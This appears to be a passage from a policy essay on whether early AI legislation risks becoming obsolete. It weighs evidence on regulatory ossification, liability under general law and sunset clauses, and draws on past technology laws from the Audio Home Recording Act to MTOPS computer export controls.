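Legislators can leave the details to an agency that can revise them. Dickinson expects this to fail too, because of what American lawyers call ossification. A US federal agency normally makes a rule by publishing a proposal, inviting comments and publishing a final version. According to the ossification thesis, courts, presidents and Congress have added so many demands for analysis and justification since the 1970s that agencies take years over each rule or issue informal guidance instead. Changing a rule generally requires the same procedure as making one, so an obsolete rule may survive because replacing it is too much work. Dickinson calls the effect "catastrophic" in fields like AI.

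Many administrative lawyers accept the thesis, but researchers who have tried to measure ossification have mostly found less than expected. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) traced the rules the US Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990 and matched them with 2,718 final rules. They compared the years up to 1975 with the years after, when ossification had supposedly set in. The department's yearly output rose by more than half, and the share of proposals it completed barely changed, from nearly 89 per cent to nearly 88 per cent.

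The department did become slower. Of the proposals it completed, it finished about 90 per cent within a year in the earlier period but only about 65 per cent in the later one. In the later period it still finished about 90 per cent within two years, and only 17 rules in the whole dataset took five years or more. Some of the extra time went into explaining the rules. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the service now had to answer public comments.

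Broader studies reach similar conclusions. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and reported that its results "largely disconfirm" the thesis. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study of 150 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules, which found barely any link between White House review and the time a rule took. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders and again found that agencies issue many rules and appear to do so quickly, though the leaders were describing their own agencies.

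Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replies that the Interior study missed most of the delay. It measured from when the department published a proposal, although agencies do much of their work before that. He cites a study of 90 EPA rules that found an average of about four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. Pierce also says the ossification thesis concerns only the hundred or so rules a year that are controversial and have large economic effects, and that averages dominated by routine rules hide the delays in this group. He concedes that nobody has studied these important rules systematically.

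The Interior data give Pierce some support. The Fish and Wildlife Service's slow rules were mainly those on endangered species. It finished slightly less than 60 per cent of these within a year, compared with nearly all of its other rules. Endangered-species rules depend on complex science and can be politically charged, and a rule on frontier AI would probably have more in common with them than with the rest.

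Agencies also revise their rules more often than the thesis suggests. Wagner, West and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic Rulemaking*, followed 183 rules at three agencies and found that 73 per cent had been revised at least once, with 462 revisions in all. Many were trivial, such as when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration corrected an "of" to an "or" in one table. But it also changed "should" to "shall" in a safety rule for concrete work, which turned a recommendation into a requirement. Agencies often acted under pressure from the groups their rules affected. In the EPA's chemical-testing programme, most revisions recorded agreements with manufacturers that the public usually heard about only afterwards. Capture may therefore be a bigger danger than paralysis for delegated rules, because they do change, but often at the request of the companies they cover.

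Even on the optimistic figures, rulemaking is slow by the standards of AI. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a threshold could be well out of date after one year of rulemaking. Those EPA rules took an average of five and a half years in total, and over that time a threshold set at the size of the largest training run would become about 7,000 times too low. An agency could set the threshold ahead of the trend, but it could not keep up by repeating the whole procedure. Nielson argues in *Optimal Ossification* that delay can be valuable in itself. Companies do need some assurance that their duties won't change every few months.

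None of this evidence bears directly on the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois, which only legislatures can change. The critics have a stronger case here, because a bill can fail at many points and an amendment competes with legislators' other priorities. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar, 2019) describes devices that lawmakers have developed to make later changes easier, such as procedures that remove the threat of a filibuster in the US Senate. But lawmakers usually have to set these up in advance, which makes the drafting of the first law more important.

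### What general law can do instead

If legislators hold back, Dickinson expects existing law to cope. He relies on the common law, the principles on negligence, contract, fraud and similar matters that judges have developed case by case, and on broadly worded statutes such as those against deceptive trade practices. Defamation is one of his examples. In 2025 the activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta, alleging that its language model had produced false claims that he took part in the Capitol riot of January 6. Defamation law has never required that a human write the words. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia case in which a telephone directory misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". In his view, an AI company is liable if a badly designed model caused the false statement, or if the company learns of it and keeps publishing it.

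Fault is harder to establish in physical accidents. A self-driving car might swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, and nobody may be able to say whether the code, the training data or an interaction between parts was at fault. Courts could then impose strict liability, which makes the manufacturer pay without proof of fault. They could also presume negligence in accidents that ordinarily happen only through negligence, and leave the company to prove otherwise. When Toyota was sued over sudden acceleration, a judge let the litigation proceed although the plaintiff's expert could not identify a precise software bug. Dickinson's other options include comparing the harm an AI system causes with the average harm that humans and other systems cause at the same task. Courts could also change nothing, in which case a victim who can't prove fault has to rely on insurance.

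*How Not to Embarrass the Future*, a shorter essay by Dickinson and Frazier (2025) for the website Lawfare, adds that lawsuits bring out facts about failures that no legislature could have anticipated. But those facts come out only after the harm has happened. Dickinson says legal responses "should come after the harm, not before the idea". That is reasonable for a defamed activist, whom a court can compensate, but much less so for the disasters that SB 53 is meant to prevent. A lawsuit also needs an injured person who knows what happened, so an incident inside a company that hurts no outsider will probably never reach a court.

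Courts can be slow even when cases reach them. Dickinson uses the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 to warn against legislation, but the Supreme Court did not narrow the Act until 2021. Dickinson and Frazier accept that courts are sometimes slow and inconsistent, and prefer this to locking in mistakes. Their preference makes sense where the harm from waiting is small or a court can remedy it afterwards.

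Dickinson accuses supporters of regulation of committing the "Nirvana Fallacy" by comparing an imperfect present with an ideal that no real institution could achieve. Salib makes the same complaint about critics of AI bills. Both are right, so real agencies should be compared with real courts, including courts that lack technical expertise and hear only the disputes that someone can afford to bring.

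General law and a narrow statute can also work together. A plaintiff with access to a company's published safety policy can more easily show that the company was careless. Dickinson fears that any special statute reopens settled principles to lobbying, but legislators can reduce that risk by stating that existing remedies still apply.

### How a useless rule becomes a harmful one

Dickinson and Frazier compare durable, technology-specific AI laws to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake". They argue that a new statute changes business models and creates compliance work that people then want to keep. A law that requires audits, such as Illinois's, creates income for auditors, consultants, software vendors and in-house staff. If the audits stop measuring anything useful, these people still have a reason to defend them, and they know the subject better than most legislators. Besides wasting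 fees, an audit that misses the real dangers can give false reassurance, and it takes up the time of safety staff who could be looking for new dangers.

But interests also become entrenched when there is no law. A company that has raised money and built products assuming that no rule applies will fight the first rule at least as hard as an auditor fights the repeal of an old one. The AI industry is also far larger than any compliance industry it is likely to support, so delay may carry the greater risk of entrenchment.

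Companies can also design products around a rule. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold of 10^26 operations could train its model with slightly fewer and use more computation when the model answers questions. An outdated threshold would then miss some dangerous models and, worse, encourage developers to build models that nobody has to report. The strength of this incentive depends on what the rule requires. Few developers would accept a weaker model just to avoid publishing a safety policy, but many might if crossing the threshold meant waiting a year for a licence.

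Early rules also harden when other jurisdictions copy them. Dickinson and Frazier describe a California flammability rule for furniture that in effect became a national standard and spread flame-retardant chemicals whose health risks people understood only later. New York and Illinois have already copied California's AI threshold, and other countries may do the same with the AI Act's categories. Copying makes a mistake harder to repeal and can make it more serious. A crude threshold does little damage while it only decides who files reports. If a later law uses the same definition to decide who needs a licence or who pays for an accident, its errors do more harm, although nobody chose the number for that purpose. Drafters can discourage such reuse by explaining what a definition is for. The furniture rule changed what manufacturers put into sofas because it set requirements for the product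 itself, whereas a shared reporting form would not change a model in that way.

An outdated law does the most direct harm when it prevents a better one. In the United States, federal law can preempt, or override, state law on the same subject. If Congress adopted a weak AI standard and barred the states from going further, the standard could become worse than nothing as it aged, because California could no longer replace it with a better one. Congress can avoid this by setting a minimum that states may add to. But Congress could also preempt state laws without passing any standard of its own, so declining to write early rules does not remove the danger.

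### Laws with an end date

Dickinson and Frazier say that doing nothing may be the best option, but they would accept targeted, temporary statutes for new risks that general law can't handle. If legislators do act, the essay recommends combining sunset clauses with "sunrise" clauses, which delay a law until, for example, an agency has staff who can evaluate the reports that companies will send in. It also recommends that the law require a review and specify who conducts it, what they measure, and which findings lead to revision or repeal.

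This concedes a good deal to the supporters of early rules, because most of the harm the critics describe comes from laws that stay in force by default, and an end date removes that default. An end date helps less with copying, because the copies don't expire with the original. With a sunrise clause, a government that dislikes a law could stop it from ever taking effect by refusing to hire the staff.

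Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators will write laws like this, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision. The same incentive counts against their own preference for general law, because legislators who want to be seen acting are unlikely to pass nothing. If they are going to legislate anyway, campaigning for end dates will probably achieve more than campaigning against legislation.

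### The rules most exposed to the objection

The objection is strongest against a permanent licence tied to a fixed technical definition. Officials would have to decide what counts as safe before anyone knew much about safety, and they would have reasons to be overcautious. Established companies would gain protection from unlicensed rivals, and companies could gain a lot of money by staying just outside the definition. Detailed requirements for building or testing models are nearly as vulnerable to the objection, particularly if only a legislature can change them. Any national standard that stops the states from setting better rules is nearly as vulnerable too.

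A compute threshold that only decides who must report is less exposed to this problem, although the risk grows each time another legislature copies it or attaches heavier duties to it. A duty to report serious incidents is the least likely to do lasting harm. It remains useful when the technology changes, companies gain little by designing around it, and it gives legislators information they need to correct their other rules. But Dickinson and Frazier warn that reports accumulate without improving anyone's understanding if the government lacks people who can assess them. They cite the environmental impact statements that US law requires for many projects, which may cost between $250,000 and $2 million each, although the government has little information about whether the benefits justify the cost. Unlike a simple duty to disclose, an impact statement can also delay a project, because an agency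 normally has to complete the statement before it can approve the project. A reporting duty for AI companies would become similarly burdensome if legislators barred companies from releasing a model until officials had approved the report.

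## Past laws that were written around the wrong technology

Legislators have often guessed wrong about technology, and enough time has passed to see the results of some of their mistakes. Some of the laws went unused, so the main loss was any protection a better law would have given. Others burdened or punished people legislators never had in mind. Winter and Bullock collected several examples in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, and court rulings and legislative records add details that change the lessons of some of them.

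### Digital tape and the MP3 player

Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to settle a long argument between record companies and makers of recording equipment. The record companies said taping music at home was illegal, and the equipment makers disagreed. Digital recording made the argument more urgent, because a copy of a digital copy sounds as good as the original. The Act let people copy music for their own use. In return, manufacturers of digital recorders had to pay royalties and build in a system that blocked copies of copies.

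Congress expected digital audio tape to become the normal way to record music at home. It imposed the new duties on "digital audio recording devices". To qualify, a device had to be able to copy a "digital musical recording", meaning an object that holds only sounds and material incidental to them. A compact disc fits that description, but a computer's hard drive does not because it also holds programs.

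Digital tape never caught on, and people began to keep music on their computers as MP3s, a format that shrinks audio files to about a twelfth of their size. The Rio, a portable player, held about an hour of music copied from a computer. The record industry sued its maker under the Act. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (O'Scannlain, 1999), a federal appeals court held that the Rio was not a digital audio recording device because it copied from hard drives. A lower court had warned that leaving hard drives out would "effectively eviscerate" the Act, because any device could escape it by passing music through a computer first. The appeals court answered that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole".

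The Senate report quoted in the ruling shows that Congress had considered computers, although Winter and Bullock write that it ignored them. The report placed the typical personal computer outside the Act because manufacturers designed and sold its recording function mainly for data and programs, while recognising that such a machine could also record music. An exemption can go out of date as easily as a duty can, and this one made most of the Act obsolete in less than seven years.

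The two sides also disagreed about what the Act was for. O'Scannlain thought it was mainly meant to protect private copying, which the Rio served well. Winter and Bullock judge the Act by its limits on serial copying and call it a complete failure. Record companies did lose the royalties they might have earned from MP3 players, while makers of older kinds of digital recorder still owed them. But applying the Act to the Rio would have done little to limit copying. MP3 files generally carried no copyright codes, so the required system would have marked them as originals, from which other machines could make further copies. The Rio as sold also had no way to pass its files on.

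Congress did not fix the definition, and disputes over it continued. The Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies, a nonprofit, collects the Act's royalties and distributes them to artists and copyright owners, according to a ruling published by the legal website Justia. In July 2014 the Alliance sued General Motors, Ford and two of their suppliers, as Edwards (2020) recounts in the appeal opinion. Justia's *Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies, Inc. v. Denso International America, Inc* (2020) reports that the devices in the cars, which contained hard drives, also fell outside the Act. Dickinson and Frazier predict that old rules will acquire defenders like the Alliance. The Alliance failed to extend the rule, but companies were still paying lawyers to argue about what the Act covered 28 years after it passed.

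### Utah's bet on one kind of signature

Utah's Digital Signature Act, which became law on 9 March 1995, was meant to help people sign documents by computer. It relied on one technique, public-key cryptography. A signer signs with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the document since. A third party, called a certification authority, checks who the signer is and issues a certificate linking that person to the public key. The Act regulated these authorities and, according to FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation*, even endorsed a particular certificate format, X.509.

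The technique worked, but Winn (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, put the number of internet contracts that relied on such certificates at close to zero. Online shops used the checks that credit-card companies had developed for telephone orders, and businesses that traded regularly agreed in advance how to identify each other. The same cryptography succeeded in Secure Sockets Layer, the system behind the padlock symbol in a web browser, which protects messages between a customer and a website without anyone signing anything. Utah's legislators had chosen a good technique but tied it to signing contracts, a use that people didn't want. The EU made a related mistake when it first drafted the AI Act around each system's intended use.

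The Act therefore never fitted the market it was written for. Biddle, in *Misplaced Priorities*, objected that it placed potentially unlimited risk on people who used digital signatures, though so few people used them that not many can have borne it. FindLaw describes a worry that such legislation would discourage later inventions and tie online commerce to a few patent owners. Winn thought such laws might hinder businesses that preferred to write their own rules. These fears were reasonable, but they are not evidence of large losses. Other states passed similar laws that dropped the endorsement of X.509 but kept the model behind it.

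Utah undid the law in stages. The Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) ended the requirement that a state agency act as a certification authority itself. That year Utah also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which doesn't specify a technology. It applies when both parties have agreed to deal electronically, and whoever wants to enforce the contract must prove that the other party signed. Some close observers were unsure that this was better. *Utah's PKI experiment* (2002) describes its author's dismay that a similar federal law gave no guidance on keys or certification authorities. He later accepted that governments shouldn't prescribe such things, then kept changing his mind.

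Utah's legislature repealed the Digital Signature Act in March 2006, eleven years after passing it. According to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*, it did so because the technology-neutral laws of 2000 had left Utah's approach out of step and because the technique had failed to catch on in the state. Phil Windley, Utah's former chief information officer, wrote in *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* (2005) that repeal was no bad thing, because nobody was using the law. The repeal bill, Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20*, still had to amend twelve other sections of the state code, including ones on limited liability companies and on licences to handle controlled drugs. Few people had a reason to defend the law, which probably made repeal easier.

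Supporters of technology-neutral law can fairly point to the act that replaced Utah's. But Utah adopted that act five years after its first one, when people knew more about how businesses made contracts online, so its legislators benefited from waiting as well as from using general wording.

### General words that reached too far

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act did more harm than either of these laws, although it names no particular technique. Congress passed the first version in 1984 to punish people who break into computers. Wording that dates largely from 1996 makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". The Act does not make clear whose permission counts, or whether breaking any condition of that permission is enough to violate the law.

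That gap mattered more as ordinary people spent more of their lives online, subject to websites' terms of service and employers' policies on personal use of office computers. Winter and Bullock point out that, on a literal reading of the law, hundreds of millions of Americans were committing crimes every week by checking social media at work or sharing a password with a partner. Prosecutors charged several people for breaking a website's terms or using an employer's network for personal reasons. Courts gradually adopted narrower readings, partly because, as one appeals court put it, "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement".

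When the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021, the wording was 25 years old, and Congress had amended the Act several times without solving the problem. This history is evidence against general wording as much as against the early legislation that Dickinson warns of. Nothing in the Act was specific enough to become visibly obsolete, and prosecutors could apply it to conduct Congress had never considered.

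The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 is harder to classify. Section 1201(a)(2) was meant to stop the trade in tools for breaking the encryption on copyrighted works. Howard Coble, a congressman who helped design the Act, said its drafters were targeting "black boxes", physical devices like the descramblers used to watch cable channels without paying. But the section bans the distribution of any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" designed mainly to break such encryption.

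The boxes never arrived, and pirates instead shared free decryption programs online. Courts applied the ban to those programs and even to web links to them. Winter and Bullock call the section misspecified because Congress banned more than it had intended. Earlier courts had treated computer code as expression, so banning its distribution raised a free speech question that Congress had not expected. The courts upheld the ban and left its wording unchanged.

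Unlike the Audio Home Recording Act, though, the section stayed useful to copyright owners when copying moved to a different technology, and it needed no amendment. Whether it failed depends on whether it was meant to stop the boxes or the decryption. If it was meant to stop decryption, the word "technology" was a good choice for enforcement, but it also extended the ban to publishing code before legislators had weighed the drawbacks.

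### A missile that did not complete an orbit

In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The negotiators wanted to keep such weapons out of space, and they wrote the ban in terms of orbit. Soon afterwards it became clear that the Soviet Union planned to use a missile that would enter an orbital path but drop onto its target before completing a full circuit. Winter and Bullock explain that an object counts as in orbit only after it has circled the Earth once, so the missile did not break the treaty. It could also evade the American system for detecting an attack.

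The United States expanded its early-warning systems until it could track these missiles, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that explicitly covered "fractional orbital missiles". For part of those twelve years, the gap may have given the Soviet Union a first-strike advantage.

But the treaty didn't create that advantage. The Soviet Union could have built the same missile without the treaty, which still prohibited weapons that stayed in orbit. A rule that misses something usually leaves people where they would have been without the rule, unless they relied on it and neglected other precautions. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, by contrast, gave prosecutors a power over ordinary computer users that they would otherwise have lacked.

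If a compute threshold misses a dangerous AI model, that is a reason to improve the threshold but a weak reason to have none, unless the threshold encourages complacency or evasion. If it wrongly covers a harmless model, however, the rule itself imposes an unnecessary burden.

### Nevada's bad definition and its useful law

The record of AB 511, Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, suggests that a law with a poor definition can still be useful and outlast that definition, though the law is usually cited as a failure. Legislators wanted to allow driverless cars on public roads under safety conditions. Calo (2011), in *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law*, knew of no law that prohibited such cars but thought AB 511 was the first to officially approve them.

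AB 511 defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses "artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates" to drive itself without a person's active intervention, and artificial intelligence as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings" (Justia's *NRS 482A.020*, 2011). Commentators soon noticed that this could include any car with automatic collision avoidance, which was already common in new cars, so the definition was wrong from the start. Stanford CIS's *Bots of the Internet, Reveal Yourselves!* reports that makers of luxury cars protested and that Calo later called the definition embarrassing.

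Nevada's AB 511 posed much less danger to ordinary new cars than Winter and Bullock suggest. They write that the state had to repeal the law to avoid effectively banning most new cars, but AB 511 left the detailed rules to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department's *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* interprets the definition to exclude crash avoidance, adaptive cruise control, parking assistance and similar systems, unless the car can also do all the driving by itself. The regulation took effect on 1 March 2012, the same day as the definition, according to *Nev. Rev. Stat. § 482A.030*, so the department excluded ordinary cars from the first day.

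The regulation also required a company to show, before testing, that its vehicles had driven at least 10,000 miles in autonomous mode. The company normally had to keep two people in each car during tests. The car had to save its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company had to report any accident within ten business days. The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2013) record a senator telling colleagues that Google and Audi were the first to obtain licences.

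A court can reject an agency's reading of a statute, so in 2013 legislators wrote the exclusion into the law itself, by 20 votes to none in the Senate and 39 to 1 in the Assembly, as Nevada Legislature's *SB313* (2013) records. A carmakers' representative said in the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2013) that the amendment drew on the laws of Florida and California, which had passed theirs after Nevada. The later states thus helped Nevada correct its mistake, although Dickinson and Frazier worry that copying spreads mistakes.

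Another carmakers' representative called the definition "sort of a moving target", and legislators changed it again in 2017. The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 482A* now defines an autonomous vehicle as one that reaches level 3, 4 or 5 on a scale of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering body. The department can adopt later versions of the scale by regulation. The 2017 changes also allowed fully autonomous cars to run with nobody inside (Stinnesbeck, 2017, *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles*). Although the technology and the definition had both changed, the duty to report a crash during testing, which depended very little on how a car drove itself, still had a deadline of ten business days.

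The revisions also let companies ask for other changes. The carmakers who supported the 2013 amendment obtained protection from claims over cars that someone else had converted. They also got the bond required for testing raised to $5 million, from between $1 million and $3 million, which they defended as a way to keep hobbyists off the road. The department, whose officials had rescued the first definition, lost some of its freedom to respond to new dangers. AB 511 had required it to set safety and performance standards, but since 2017 its regulations may not impose additional requirements on testing or operation.

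Nevada's law was also easy to fix because companies wanted the permission it gave them and so had good reason to help legislators. AI developers have less reason to help fix a law that mainly adds to their duties, and may prefer to let it become outdated. For legislators writing AI laws, the most useful part of the example is probably the 2011 arrangement, which let an agency correct a bad definition before it did any harm.

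### Why the cases cannot show how often laws fail

Nevada's law looks worse in Winter and Bullock's summary than in the state's own records. They chose their cases to show how rules become misspecified, so they had a reason to emphasise what went wrong. The cases do illustrate the problem well. Legislators can write rules for a product that never sells, exempt something that later becomes important, or use words so general that they cover half the population.

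They also say that rules for emerging technologies are "often" misspecified, but a set of hand-picked failures cannot show that. They acknowledge that they made no detailed comparison with rules in other fields. Comparing technology laws with each other would be just as important, because failures are much easier to find than successes. A bad definition leads to lawsuits, repeals and articles by law professors, but people have little reason to write about one that holds up for thirty years.

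A better estimate would start from a complete list, such as every technology law that Congress passed in the 1990s. Researchers would then record when each law's categories stopped fitting, if they did, and how long the repair took. Wagner and colleagues did something similar for agency rules. In the cases here, repair took between two years, in Nevada, and 25 years, for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, while the Audio Home Recording Act was never repaired. These cases show that a bad category can last for decades, but averaging their repair times would not give a reliable estimate of the chance that a new AI law will be stuck with one.

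## Past numerical limits that had to be revised repeatedly

A numerical limit should be easier to revise than a definition. The closest precedent for AI's compute thresholds is a set of US export controls on powerful computers. Officials raised the main limit seven times between 1994 and 2002, which kept it roughly in line with the computer market. By 2000, however, government experts thought the limit relied on the wrong measure, and officials did not replace that measure until 2006.

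The government wanted to stop other countries from using American computers to design missiles and nuclear weapons, so it required a licence to export the fastest ones. It rated speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Manufacturers calculated the rating from a machine's design, and it measured the hardware's maximum speed regardless of the program. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explains in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* that such a rating has to be a single number that is easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit. Training compute has similar advantages, although it does not measure speed.

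| Limit (MTOPS) | Date | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 195 | 1991 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1,500 | February 1994 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 7,000 | January 1996 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| 12,300 | August 1999 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| 20,000 | Announced February 2000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| 28,000 | October 2000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| 85,000 | January 2001 | All buyers in tier 3 |
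| 190,000 | March 2002 | All buyers in tier 3 |

In 1996 the government sorted countries by risk into four tiers. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Israel. Until October 2000, military buyers in Tier 3 countries faced a lower limit than civilian buyers.

Published histories differ slightly on the dates. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (Winter and Bullock) puts the rise to 85,000 in 2000, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* dates the rule to 19 January 2001. McLoughlin and Fergusson's report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), places the 195 limit in 1992 and also records the final rise to 190,000.

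The increase from 195 to 85,000 was about 436-fold over nine and a half years, or 1.9 times a year, which is a doubling every 13 months. The largest AI training runs, growing fivefold a year, would increase by the same factor in less than four years. The rise in the limit was also uneven. The civilian limit did not change from January 1996 to August 1999, then rose twelvefold in about 18 months.

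Without these revisions, the controls would soon have covered ordinary desktop computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktops in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, which would have made them supercomputers under the 1991 definition.

When officials raised the main control level, they missed some figures elsewhere in the rules. One export regulation, on how quickly agencies had to process licence applications, contained its own figure of 500 MTOPS, which officials "repeatedly overlooked", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). A legislature that copies a compute threshold into several laws can expect the same problem.

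### Keeping up with the market

*System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examines how the government chose its new limits. In August 2000, manufacturers expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so officials set the limit at 28,000. Officials reportedly chose the 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS the same way, since that was the rating of a popular kind of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

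Officials had a sensible reason to raise the limits. If a foreign buyer can easily get a computer elsewhere, refusing to sell an American one costs the manufacturer money and protects nobody. But a 1997 law required the president to explain what military uses each new limit would permit and how those uses would affect national security. The president's August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military applications that ran on computers below the new limit. Forty-seven of the 172 had run on computers between the old limit of 20,000 and the new one. GAO found no assessment of what it would mean for Russia or China to run any of them.

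The government revised the limit often, mostly in response to what companies were about to sell. This kept ordinary computers out of the licensing system but did little to ensure that the limit still served its purpose. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by raising a compute threshold whenever too many models crossed it, without asking whether those models were dangerous.

### What the controls achieved while they fitted

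In the mid-1990s, the controls did restrict something scarce. GAO's *National Security Issues and Foreign Availability for High Performance Computer Exports* (1998) found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market. Japan and Germany had similar export controls. A US official said Russia had never built a computer faster than about 2,000 MTOPS, and observers thought it was three to ten years behind the West. China had built machines rated at roughly 2,500 MTOPS, and India had built machines rated at roughly 2,000. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and American exporters reported losing no sales there to foreign competitors.

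A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained high-performance computers after the United States had refused several requests to sell them to Russia for nuclear-related work. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) reports that exporters illegally sent 17 computers there after the 1996 revision. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the computers to a commercial computing centre in the same town. The 1996 revision had also left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military, and the number of licences issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

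The evidence shows that the controls kept computers scarce for some years, but not how much this improved safety, because nobody measured how long the controls delayed any weapon. A Department of Energy study described by GAO concluded that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, particularly if a treaty banned test explosions. A country building its first simple weapon could manage with personal computers. American engineers had designed the F-22, the most advanced US fighter aircraft of its time, on a machine rated at only 958 MTOPS. Commerce Department officials argued that computing power was a secondary consideration for many military uses, while the Defense Department called it critical.

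Government agencies had also disagreed about how long the scarcity would last. *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, argued that some computers were already impossible to control, and the executive branch relied on it when loosening the rules. GAO objected that the study offered no data for its claim that machines rated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were beyond control. GAO's own inquiry suggested that foreign competition had not yet forced the government to loosen the rules that much, so the revision may have come too early.

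### How clusters defeated the measure

The limits applied to individual computers, but during the 1990s it became easier to network many ordinary machines into a cluster, where they work on parts of the same problem at once. Each machine fell below the limit, so its buyer needed no licence. By 2000, engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine.

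Clusters were imperfect substitutes for supercomputers. An analysis by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cited by GAO, found that clusters of commercial parts performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers. They took a lot of skilled labour to run, and some problems could not be divided into parts. But linking the machines added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost, and the software was widely available. The laboratory warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". One of the two clusters pictured in GAO's report was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

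Raising the limit to 70,000 would have removed the immediate inconsistency, but someone could then have built a larger cluster. Lowering the limit would have caught many harmless computers. GAO also reported that government and industry experts considered MTOPS a poor measure even of a single machine, because it depended heavily on processor speed and ignored factors such as how quickly the processor could retrieve data from memory.

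These problems emerged gradually. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete in the year the MTOPS measure came into use. *Building on the Basics* raised the problem of clusters in 1995. Officials, manufacturers and academics at a meeting in 1997 still thought MTOPS adequate for a single processor, but they advised the government to re-examine any such measure every two years. Experts did not agree that MTOPS had failed until about 2000, after clusters had exceeded the limit.

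### Why the measure lasted until 2006

Congress had made the MTOPS measure hard to remove. The 1997 law (Counsel Stack, *50 U.S.C. § 4604*) required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The president could raise that threshold after reporting to Congress and waiting, at first for 180 days and later for 60. The law explicitly allowed him to set a new level of "composite theoretical performance", the formula behind MTOPS, but gave him no explicit power to choose a different formula.

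Even the power to change the number worked badly. President Clinton reported to Congress in August 2000 that he was raising the notification level to 28,000 MTOPS, and the change took effect on 26 February 2001. By then he had already ordered a further rise to 85,000, which took effect on 20 March, so the 28,000 level was in force for 22 days.

In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful standard for them existed, but that the law obliged him to keep them. He recommended that his successor ask Congress to repeal the requirement. In May 2003 the House rejected repeal by 217 votes to 207. Congress had passed the 1997 law after learning that weapons complexes in Russia and China had obtained American machines, and many members still worried about proliferation. Their vote suggests that an obsolete rule can survive because legislators care about its purpose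 and fear that nothing will replace it. Dickinson and Frazier expect people who profit from a rule to keep it alive, but the computer industry mostly wanted this one repealed.

Experts also disagreed about a replacement. The alternatives that GAO collected included:

- counting the processors in a machine, which was simple, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor;
- testing machines on a standard program, although the result could change with the operating system, and designers might build machines to do badly on the test;
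- tying the limit to sales figures or to a list of the world's 500 fastest computers, so that it would rise automatically.

An automatic limit would have saved officials much work. But as one government official objected to the sales-based version, it would have followed the market rather than national security, and it would have done nothing about clusters. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that supporters of MTOPS argued an imperfect benchmark was better than none.

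The measure finally went after a government review in 2004 and an agreement in December 2005 among the 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and on goods with military uses. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, takes the speed of each processor on high-precision arithmetic, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

*APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ*

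*R* is a processor's speed in trillions of operations per second. *W* is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors apply one instruction to a long list of numbers and were typical of specialised supercomputers. The weights reflect how much of its theoretical speed each kind of machine usually reached in practice. The new limit was 0.75.

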